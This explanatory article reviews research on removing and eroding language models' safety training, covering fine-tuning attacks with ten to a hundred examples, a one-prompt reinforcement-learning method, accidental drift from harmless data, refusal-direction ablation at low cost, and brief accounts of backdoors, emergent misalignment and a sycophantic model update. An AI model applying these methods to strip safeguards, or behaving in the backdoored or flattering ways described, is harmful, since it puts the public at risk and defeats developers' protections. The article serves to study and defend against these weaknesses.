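# Removing and hijacking the safety training of language models, and how the results spread

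## What is safety training, and who is able to change it?

Safety training, which researchers usually call safety alignment, trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Developers do most of it late, after the model has learned most of what it will know. Like everything else the model has learned, the results are stored in its weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who can change the weights can therefore change the safety alignment. Some people do this deliberately because they want a model that never refuses, while others do it without noticing when they train a model on something harmless.

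### How developers make a model

A large language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model through a huge collection of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the whole process, including the data, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained their larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on about 5.5 trillion tokens. They then trained it in a shorter stage, called midtraining, on text chosen to strengthen its mathematics, code and general knowledge.

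The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal, including chemistry and computer intrusion if the training text covered them, but it only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists.

In instruction tuning, the developer collects instructions paired with good answers and trains the model to produce those answers. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a plain-language guide for engineers, places this step in post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining.

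Safety alignment is mostly additional post-training. According to *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), most developers rely on two methods, both applied after pretraining. In the supervised method, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals and trains the model to give the refusal, as in instruction tuning. In the preference method, the developer takes two answers to the same request, marks one as better, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes an example of the preference method. For unsafe requests, the developers used a refusal as the preferred answer and their partly trained model's reply as the rejected one. They compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote when instructed to, and chose the model's.

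Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an older and more elaborate version of the preference method. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer then trains the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Türkoğlu describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way from GPT-3 in 2022, with about 40 people doing the ranking. Training of this sort shifts how likely a model is to say something, rather than installing rules. In that work, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on a test of toxic writing only when the prompt asked for respectful text.

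Safety training also takes much less computation than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, the supervised and reinforcement learning stages together took less than 2 percent as much computation as GPT-3's pretraining (about 65 units against 3,640). The proportion has probably grown since. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training their 32-billion-weight base model and about 9 days on post-training, though days are a rough measure because the team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. Both figures cover all of post-training, including mathematics, coding and ordinary conversation, so the share spent on refusals must be smaller.

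The one important exception to this late timing is filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the pretraining text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download. It then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous information. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place and changes whether the model will share it, so the two methods can hold up very differently when somebody tampers with the weights.

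### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, distinguishes safeguards that developers build into a model's weights from those that operate around the model. Trained refusals are built into the weights. The provider of a chat product can also surround the model with filters that screen requests and answers, monitors that look for patterns of abuse, and checks on who the customer is.

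The whole outer layer works only while the provider runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who runs the model themselves can switch the filters off, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls trivial. Refusals are built into the weights, so they provide most of the protection in a downloaded model. The safety gap is the amount they hold back, or the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sets out to measure it.

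An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and the training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders reach it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights.

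A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A website can remove its copy, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working. A closed model would also be impossible to recall if its weights were stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

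### Ways of changing a finished model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that the model writes drafts in the firm's style. The procedure is the same when the examples are harmful.

An adapter greatly reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a model. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only a small set of added weights, which people can share as a separate file. Türkoğlu cites an experiment that fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights in under 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

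Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training. For example, someone with one version of a model tuned for French and another tuned for arithmetic can average the two in the hope of getting both skills. Professional developers also merge models. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results.

In distillation, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a shop could have a large, expensive model answer customers' questions for a month, then train a small model on those answers and use the small model instead. This requires access to the teacher's text but not its weights.

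Compression stores each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. OpenAI stored most of the weights in gpt-oss at about 4 bits each, and the smaller of the two models, which has 21 billion weights, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, an amount many laptops have.

### Who can change what

Users of a chat service have the least ability to change a model's safety training. A cleverly worded request (a jailbreak) sometimes gets an answer that the developer trained the model to withhold. But it doesn't change the weights, so the next user gets the same model, and the provider can close the account.

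A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service changes the model's weights indirectly. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain that the customer uploads examples but has no control over how the training runs. The provider picks the method, can filter the upload, and serves the resulting model from its own machines. This process is vulnerable because the provider aligns the model before the customer's fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues write that providers do not usually repeat the safety alignment afterwards, because doing so for every customer is too expensive and may undermine the results of the fine-tuning.

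This kind of access is shrinking at OpenAI, whose service features in much of the early research. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new training jobs on July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers lose it on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Other hosts still allow some customers to train models. On Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could continue to train those two models.

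Someone who has a model's open weights can do everything listed in the previous section and can also edit the weights directly. No provider sees the training data or the requests later sent to the model. Money and skill limit what this person can do. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the risk from them comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This is a reasonable argument about the largest models, but it gives little reassurance about a model that runs on a laptop. Tse and colleagues also note that the argument weakens once one capable group modifies a large model and puts it online, because everyone else can then skip the training.

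Someone who contributes training data may never touch a model. They might publish a dataset that others reuse, or write some of the examples that a company buys. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found that researchers studying fine-tuning attacks most often assume the attacker slips examples into the data and has no access to the weights. This is one route to model hijacking, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it serves the attacker's purpose while still seeming to do its own job.

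The last party able to change safety training is the publisher of a model or adapter that other people build on. The publisher has full control over what goes into the file but no control over what happens to it after release. Several people or groups often modify an open-weight model in turn, by training it further or merging it with another model. Casper and colleagues warn that any one of them could introduce harmful behaviour, and that it would be hard to establish afterwards who did. Accidental flaws can spread too. If a popular base model has a flaw, products built on it are likely to share it, and a corrected version helps only those who install it.

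### Four outcomes that people confuse

News reports and even some research papers use "broken safety" for several different things. They call for different tests and different remedies.

Safeguard removal is any deliberate change to a model's weights that makes it stop refusing. The model may otherwise be about as competent and polite as before. The person running it usually wanted this change, so the danger is to the public, because the model may no longer refuse when someone asks it for help with a crime.

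Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Huang and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of an attack, in which the customer's data contains no harmful examples, and cite several experiments in which models still became less safe. Li and colleagues prefer the word "drift", because a model can also move in the other direction and start refusing harmless requests. Users unknowingly rely on protections that the maker of the product never checked. The problem for the public is that any number of well-meaning businesses can produce such models.

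A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be an odd word, a topic or a switch of language. Without it the model behaves normally, so a model can work well for months and then harm its user. The public has to rely on inspections, which will probably pass the model because the testers do not know the trigger.

The fourth outcome is a change in the model's whole character. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow bad task makes it behave badly more generally, even in conversations unrelated to that task. A user may get malicious advice in reply to an innocent question, and a developer who tests only the narrow task would miss this wider behaviour.

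Real cases can combine these. Li and colleagues note that a single attack may both plant a backdoor and make the model refuse less often in general. The most common measure, the compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, and it is incomplete. A high rate doesn't show whether someone removed the refusals deliberately or lost them by mistake. A backdoored model can refuse every request on the test if none contains the trigger. And because the test includes only harmful requests, it doesn't directly measure how the model treats people who ask for nothing wrong.

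## How much training does it take to undo a model's refusals?

Undoing a model's refusals usually takes very little training. In experiments on models of up to about 20 billion weights, researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned a model on a hundred harmful examples, and often on just ten, and found that it then answered most of the requests it used to refuse. In 2026 a Microsoft team needed only one prompt. The amount depends on the model, the training method and the choice of examples, and the reported percentages also depend on how researchers define a refusal.

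In an early demonstration in 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could remove a finished model's safety alignment. They also showed that customers could weaken it unintentionally by training on ordinary data. One of their training sets had only ten handwritten examples, none of them harmful. The same year, Yang and colleagues found that a hundred harmful examples were enough to remove the alignment when they retrained all of a model's weights.

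Both findings have held up, and researchers have since reduced what an attacker needs. Training an adapter often works as well as retraining all the weights, and some methods need no harmful answers to train on. The evidence has also improved, because later teams have run many methods on the same models and scored them with the same test. The early teams each used their own data and scoring, so nobody could say which method was the most dangerous.

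### Prompts, fine-tuning and editing compared

*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, which Gong, Ran and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2025, compares three ways to make a model stop refusing. The simplest is to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The second is fine-tuning, and the third is model editing, which makes a targeted change to a small part of the weights to replace particular responses.

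They used three models from different developers, each with about 7 billion weights: Llama 2, Beaver and Mistral. They sent each model 50 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. Before any tampering, Llama 2 answered 2 percent of the requests, Beaver 40 percent and Mistral 64 percent, so Mistral had much less safety to lose.

Changing the system prompt did little. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests under every system prompt, including three that other researchers had written to encourage harmful answers, but one of those three raised Mistral's compliance rate to 90 percent.

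Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method. After Gong and colleagues trained an adapter on 100 harmful requests with answers, Llama 2 answered 88 percent of the test requests, Beaver 86 percent and Mistral 92 percent. With only ten of those examples, the rates were 91, 79 and 89 percent. The adapters amounted to half a percent or less of each model's weights. General ability changed little in the runs with ten examples. Llama 2's average accuracy on three standard tests fell by less than one percentage point, and the other two models improved slightly. Gong and colleagues estimate that running and scoring six kinds of fine-tuning on ten examples takes about 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

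The choice of examples can matter more than their number. With ten examples from a different collection, the same kind of training raised Llama 2's compliance rate from 2 percent to only 8 percent. With all 100 examples from that collection, the rate rose to 75 percent. Examples about one kind of harm can also weaken a model's refusals on other kinds. Gong and colleagues made three sets of ten examples, each about a single kind of harm, and tested Llama 2 only on the other kinds. Its compliance rate still rose by 53 to 68 percentage points.

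They also retested the ten harmless examples from Qi and colleagues. With an adapter, Llama 2's compliance rate rose from 2 to 39 percent and Mistral's from 64 to 79 percent, while Beaver's fell from 40 to 29 percent. Qi and colleagues had designed the examples to work with a particular system prompt. This test left that prompt out, so the figures may understate the examples' effect.

Gong and colleagues then built a method that needs no harmful answers. It trains the model to represent harmful requests internally much like everyday questions. In the best run, Llama 2 answered 83 percent of the test requests, and its general ability score fell by about one point. The method requires control over the training procedure, so a customer who can only upload examples to a hosted service could not use it.

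Model editing was less reliable. It succeeded on Llama 2 but failed on Beaver and Mistral, often damaging their general ability. The team later tried one version of each method on three more models, with these results:

| Harmful requests answered (percent) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tampering | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Changed system prompt | 0 | 17 | 25 |
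| Supervised fine-tuning | 89 | 86 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning without harmful answers | 83 | 68 | 69 |
| Model editing | 65 | 55 | 74 |

With 50 test requests, a single reply changes the result by two percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between the system prompt and the other three methods is far too large to be due to chance.

### Which models resist, and what repeated training leaves behind

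Gong and colleagues compared very different kinds of attack but found no model that withstood fine-tuning. Zhang, Li and colleagues reported a partial exception in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They collected 390 harmful requests on 13 subjects and paired each one with a harmful answer and a refusal. They fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion weights and tested them on 1,900 other harmful requests. A vote among three models determined whether each reply was counted as unsafe.

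Before the training, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35 percent of the requests, Mistral to 53 percent, GLM-4 to 25 percent and Gemma 2 to 2 percent. After supervised training with an ordinary adapter, the rates for the first three models rose to between 74 and 78 percent, but Gemma 2's rose to only 9 percent.

Stronger methods undid more of Gemma 2's refusals. Supervised training of all its weights raised its compliance rate to 51 percent. The most effective method trained only an adapter, but it taught the model to imitate the harmful answers and to prefer them to refusals at the same time. This raised Gemma 2's rate to 80 percent, slightly above the other three models. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why Gemma 2 was harder to change, because its developer, Google DeepMind, has not published the training data. A low compliance rate before tampering, or even after one kind of attack,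 is poor evidence that a model will resist other kinds.

The other three models needed very little training data. With the ordinary adapter, one example per subject (13 in total) raised their scores sharply, and the scores levelled off at about five per subject. Every method stopped improving before reaching the full 390 examples.

The models lost more general ability with the ordinary adapter than with the combined method. Averaged over the four models and four standard tests, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 68.5 with the ordinary adapter, but only to 73.6 with the combined method. Some of the ordinary adapter's larger loss came from the way the tests are marked. In one reading test, about 22 percent of Llama 3.1's answers were not in the required format, and the marking program counted them as errors even if they were otherwise correct.

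Zhang and colleagues also tested repeated cycles in which one person removes a model's safeguards and another restores them. They put Llama 3.1 through five rounds, using safety preference data for the repairs. Each removal tended to be slightly less effective than the last, and each repair left more unsafe behaviour behind. General ability declined modestly. With a smaller set of repair data, the first repair reduced the unsafe share only from 74 to 63 percent, and the share settled at about 77 percent over the later rounds. Even repairing the model with the attack's own examples, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, did not return it to its original state.

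Gong and colleagues likewise found that their attacks weakened over three rounds, although their repair method restored Llama 2 and Beaver much more fully. These studies cover too few rounds and models to generalise about long chains of modification. Still, someone who downloads a repaired model can't assume that it behaves like the original.

### A single prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced the training data to one harmful request with no answer attached. Microsoft reported on its security blog in February 2026 that this was enough to reliably remove the safety alignment of 15 language models from six families (gpt-oss, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen), each with between 7 and 20 billion weights. One was the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 that had resisted ordinary adapters in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

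The team used reinforcement learning, which developers normally use to improve a model's behaviour, but changed the grading. The model writes several answers to the request, and a second model, the judge, grades those that comply higher than those that refuse.

"One prompt" describes the data that the researchers supplied, but it understates the amount of training. The model repeatedly produces answers and learns from them after a judge grades them, and most of what it learns comes from those grades. An attacker still doesn't have to collect harmful examples or write harmful answers.

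The effect also spread well beyond the subject of the prompt, which was fairly mild and mentioned neither violence nor crime. Microsoft found that the smaller gpt-oss model became more vulnerable in every category of SorryBench, a broad refusal test. Gong and colleagues likewise found that ten examples about one kind of harm weaken refusals about others. Microsoft's approach also worked on an image generator, this time with ten prompts from one category.

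The Microsoft post gives a count of models and a chart for one of them, but no table of compliance rates before and after training. This evidence supports the claim that one prompt can be enough for a wide range of models, but readers cannot use it to rank the method against those tested by Zhang and colleagues. Microsoft also says that small amounts of data can shift safety behaviour without harming a model's usefulness, but gives no figures. This is plausible because Gong and colleagues measured losses in usefulness of about a point or less in several of their most effective runs.

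All of these experiments used open-weight models, but Zhang and colleagues cite tests in which researchers also defeated the moderation on hosted fine-tuning services.

### Erosion by harmless data

Most people fine-tune a model to make it better at some ordinary job. In these cases the loss of safety is usually much smaller, and harder to measure and explain.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, tried to find out which features of a fine-tuning dataset damage a model's safety training. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 separately on six datasets. Four were harmless and covered general instructions, electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity. The other two paired harmful requests with harmful answers. They then attacked each model with three automated jailbreak methods, so the results show how well the models withstood deliberate attacks rather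 than how often they answered harmful requests asked directly.

The attacks succeeded 18.8 percent of the time on the original model. After training on harmless data, the average success rate was 20.0 percent for engineering, 20.4 percent for general instructions, and 21.7 percent for law and cybersecurity alike. After training on the two harmful datasets, the averages were 42.5 and 61.7 percent. General ability barely changed in any of the six models.

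The increases from harmless data are very small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests, each tried with the three attacks, so the largest increase, 2.9 percentage points, would be seven more successes in 240 attempts. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that a legal dataset is more dangerous than an engineering one. Pandey and colleagues stopped each training run at the same level of error to compare the datasets fairly, so a customer who trains for longer might see a larger effect.

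Pandey and colleagues next measured 13 features of the datasets and found six that stood out for their correlation with the attacks' success. Attacks succeeded more often on models trained on longer answers, more toxic language in the requests or answers, and requests with a more negative tone. They also succeeded more often where the requests used a more varied vocabulary and the answers a less varied one. The strongest correlations were about 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

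These correlations are much weaker evidence than they appear. The strongest ones have a reported probability of about 0.001 of arising by chance. That matches a calculation with 18 data points, the number you get by counting each of the six datasets three times, once per attack. But three attacks on the same model are not independent evidence about its training data. With six data points, a correlation at least as strong as 0.71 would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time.

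A more basic difficulty is that two of the six datasets were deliberately harmful. These two produced by far the most vulnerable models and also had toxic language and long answers. Almost any feature that distinguishes them from the other four will therefore correlate with vulnerability, whether or not it matters in harmless data. Among the harmless datasets, the pattern can reverse. Of the engineering, general and legal datasets, engineering had the longest answers on average and legal the shortest, but legal produced the largest increase in vulnerability and engineering the smallest. The legal data also scored as less toxic than the general instructions.

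Pandey and colleagues also propose that features of the training data, such as toxic requests, shift the model's internal activations, and that this shift weakens its safeguards. Their statistical method can distinguish this causal chain from a coincidence only if no other difference between the datasets explains the result, but the datasets also differed in subject, source and size (from 476 to 52,002 examples). A more convincing test would change a single feature of one harmless dataset, such as the length of the answers, and repeat the training several times.

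Other experiments show that accidental erosion can be larger. Gong and colleagues trained their three original models on 1,000 mathematics problems. When they retrained all the weights, Llama 2's compliance rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, Beaver's from 40 to 48 percent and Mistral's from 64 to 90 percent. The first two increases amount to only four extra replies each out of 50, while Mistral's amounts to 13. When they trained an adapter instead, Mistral's rate rose to 80 percent and Beaver's fell slightly. All three models became better at mathematics, so a developer who checked only that skill would have considered the training a success.

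Even data meant to improve safety can make a model less safe. Gong and colleagues tried to repair the Llama 2 model trained on mathematics by giving it 1,000 requests with safe answers, and its compliance rate rose from 10 to 61 percent. Zhang and colleagues tried six repair methods on Gemma 2, which the ordinary adapter had not harmed much. One method raised its share of unsafe answers from 9 to about 42 percent, two others raised it to 28 and 25 percent, and the remaining three left it almost unchanged. A possible reason is that safety preference datasets often mark the milder of two answers as the better one, even though it still isn't a refusal, so a model that used to refuse nearly everything harmful may learn from them to reply.

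### How researchers score a refusal

All of these results depend on how researchers decide whether a reply counts as a refusal. The cheapest method is to search the reply for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as compliance. Researchers can also give the request and the reply to another model and ask it whether the reply is harmful. Having people read the replies is slow and expensive, so researchers usually do it only for a sample.

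The three ways can give very different results for the same replies. Suppose that a tester asks a model five times for help with a burglary. The keyword search looks for stock phrases, the judge model decides whether the reply attempts the task, and a human expert decides whether it would help a burglar:

| Invented reply | Keyword search | Judge model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain refusal | Refused | Refused | Refused |
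| An apology, then a workable plan | Refused | Complied | Complied |
| A confident plan that could not work | Complied | Complied | No real help |
| "Certainly", then the same words over and over | Complied | No attempt | No real help |
| Advice on protecting a house from burglars | Complied | No attempt | No real help |
| **Compliance rate** | **60 percent** | **40 percent** | **20 percent** |

The keyword search gives the highest rate and misses the only dangerous reply. This weakness matters especially in experiments that remove safeguards, because careless training can leave a model unable to write coherently. Gong and colleagues found that when they trained Llama 2 too aggressively, its general ability collapsed and its score for harmful answers fell to nearly zero. A keyword search could have counted the same gibberish as almost complete compliance.

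Human readers sometimes give higher scores than a judge model, depending largely on the question they are asked. In Gong and colleagues' tests of the untouched models, the readers and the judge model both gave Llama 2 a score of 2 percent, but the readers gave Beaver 44 percent to the judge's 40, and Mistral 76 percent to the judge's 64. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 replies by hand and found that people agreed with their three judge models 84 percent of the time. Errors of this size cannot explain a jump from 2 to 80 percent, but they could easily hide or produce a change of two or three points, like those Pandey and colleagues found with harmless data.

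Scores also depend on the test questions. With the same judge, Gong and colleagues scored Mistral at 64 percent on 50 requests and 78 percent on the full set of 346 from which those 50 were drawn. Zhang and colleagues found that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 35 percent of plain requests, but Pandey and colleagues scored the same model at only 19 percent while attacking it. The Zhang test included requests for legal, financial and health advice, which many people would not expect a model to refuse. A compliance rate is therefore most useful for comparing a model's behavior on the same test before and after training, and percentages from different papers should not be ranked against each other.

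## Why is safety training so easy to undo?

Researchers disagree about why a few examples can undo safety training, but most explanations assume that this training changes less of the model than its results suggest. One account holds that it mainly changes how an answer begins. Another holds that refusal depends on a simple feature of the model's internal activity, which someone with the weights can delete. Other researchers focus on the later training. Some argue that new data disrupts refusals when it resembles the data used to teach them, while others argue that the model forgets them.

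A good explanation has to account for why so few examples can undo safety training, why the damage spreads to subjects the examples never mention while other skills survive, and why harmless data has such unpredictable effects.

### The opening words

Trained refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, and 96 percent of its replies began with one of two stock phrases. A 7-billion-weight version of Gemma began almost 97 percent of its replies with a single phrase.

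The team then tried the same requests on the base models, which had no safety training. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers 69 percent of the time and Gemma's 85 percent. But when the researchers began the answer with a few words of refusal and let the model continue, the rates fell to between 1 and 16 percent, depending on the model and the words. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the first few tokens of an answer.

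To see whether real safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model, one token at a time. They gave both models a request and the beginning of a harmful answer written in advance, then recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each possible token, weighted by the token's probability in the chat model. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities.

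For example, suppose the trained model starts with a refusal 98% of the time and the base model does so 10% of the time. If we count only "refusal" and "anything else" as possible openings, the divergence is about 2.2. If the two models assign probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 to a later word, the divergence there is less than 0.001. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the measured divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer.

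A second invented example shows why this makes safety fragile. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98 percent of the time, and always completes a refusal it has begun. After any other opening, it gives a harmful answer 90 percent of the time. The probability of a harmful answer is then 2 percent × 90 percent, or 1.8 percent. Now suppose further training lowers the probability of a refusal opening to 10 percent, but doesn't change how the model continues after either kind of opening. The probability of a harmful answer rises to 90 percent × 90 percent, or 81 percent, which is 45 times as high.

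Real fine-tuning looks similar. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the model's errors were largest at the first few tokens, because it had assigned very little probability to a compliant opening. Larger errors change the weights more, so the probabilities of these tokens moved furthest. The compliance rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two weight updates, 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six.

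According to Qi and colleagues, safety training concentrates on the opening of a response because the usual methods rarely show a model how to recover from a bad start. People who write example refusals do not begin them with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad start, so there is nothing to penalise.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why most of a long refusal teaches a model very little. When a model trains on an example, the correction to its score for the right token is proportional to one minus the probability it already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, and a later word 0.99 because the sentence has become predictable, the corrections are proportional to 0.95 and 0.01.

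The proof assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, which is too strong an assumption for ordinary language. When Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful requests, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening, then levelled off without approaching certainty. They consider a probability of around 0.5 high for open-ended text. This supports a milder version of the argument, in which the model learns less from later tokens than from early ones but still learns something.

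*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) goes further and attributes the problem to next-token training itself, whichever safety method a developer uses. Newer experiments suggest that shallow safety training is common but not inevitable. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe text much further into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess a request before answering it, and the effect of its training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of being concentrated in the first few tokens.

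#### How far the opening explains fine-tuning

If the opening tokens matter as much as this account claims, protecting them should preserve a model's refusals through further training. Qi and colleagues tested this by penalising changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. Before the training, Llama 2 answered 1.5 percent of harmful requests and Gemma 1.8 percent. Afterwards the rates were:

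| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary training | Llama 2, opening protected | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 89 | 5 | 82 | 2 |
| Summaries of chats | 23 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Database queries | 15 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mathematics problems | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The protected models learned the three harmless tasks about as well as the others, except that Llama 2 scored four points lower in mathematics. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes a defence based on a similar idea, but someone who has the weights can train the model without it.

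The table also suggests how harmless data could erode safety. Harmless examples teach a model to open its answers helpfully, and the habit may carry over to harmful requests. But Gemma barely changed after training on the same data that raised Llama 2's rate to 23 percent. This explanation suggests looking for the damage at the start of an answer, but it doesn't predict which models will become less safe.

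Shallow safety training also can't be the whole explanation, because deeper training can be undone too. Qi and colleagues taught Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after the start of a harmful answer. In tests that supplied such a start, the model went on to produce harmful content 42 to 57 percent of the time before this training and only 3 to 5 percent afterwards. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the retrained model, though in several cases less completely. A person who can train the weights can change deep behaviour as well as shallow behaviour.

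A safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can switch to harmful content even well into a refusal. They argue that the more basic weakness is a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of text it has just produced, at any point in the answer.

### A direction inside the model

The second account concerns how a model comes to refuse a request. As a model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Each list can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a refusal direction, along which the activations for requests the model refuses differ from those for requests it answers.

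Suppose a model's activations contain only two numbers, one representing the content of a request, such as chemistry, and the other representing refusal. Harmless chemistry questions average (3, 0) and harmful ones average (3, 4). Subtracting the first average from the second gives the refusal direction, (0, 4), which lies entirely along the second number.

We delete the refusal component by projection, which removes the part of an arrow that lies along a chosen direction and keeps the rest. The harmful request at (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). This removes the refusal but keeps the chemistry, so the later layers receive the same numbers as they would for a harmless question. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the refusal direction is usually a blend of many of them, but the operation is the same.

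When Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to answer them. Adding the direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. For example, one refused to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous.

Someone with the weights can make the deletion permanent by editing them so that the model no longer produces this part of its activations. Researchers call this refusal ablation, or abliteration. It needs no training or examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

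The geometric account, unlike the one based on opening words, could explain how ten examples about one kind of harm, or Microsoft's single mild prompt, can affect refusals about everything else. If refusals on many subjects depend on the same internal signal, training that weakens the signal for one subject will weaken it for the others.

It also explains why models keep their skills. In the largest model of each of the five families Arditi and colleagues studied, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. But all five models lost between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which a model might otherwise hold back, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean the models lost knowledge.

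#### One direction or several

Even in the original experiments, one direction did not explain every refusal. After Arditi and colleagues edited the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it answered 80 percent of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt, but only 23 percent with it. For the 70-billion-weight version, the figures were 63 and 4 percent. Some other part of the model could evidently still produce refusals when the system prompt called for them. The edited Qwen models behaved much the same with or without a system prompt.

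It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the further a model gets into a harmful answer, the more clearly its internal state distinguishes that answer from a harmless one, even as it carries on writing. In these cases the model still seems to recognise harm, but that recognition no longer controls what it does.

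In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) more directly challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cone-shaped regions of directions that do so. Any direction between two directions in a cone also controls refusal. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

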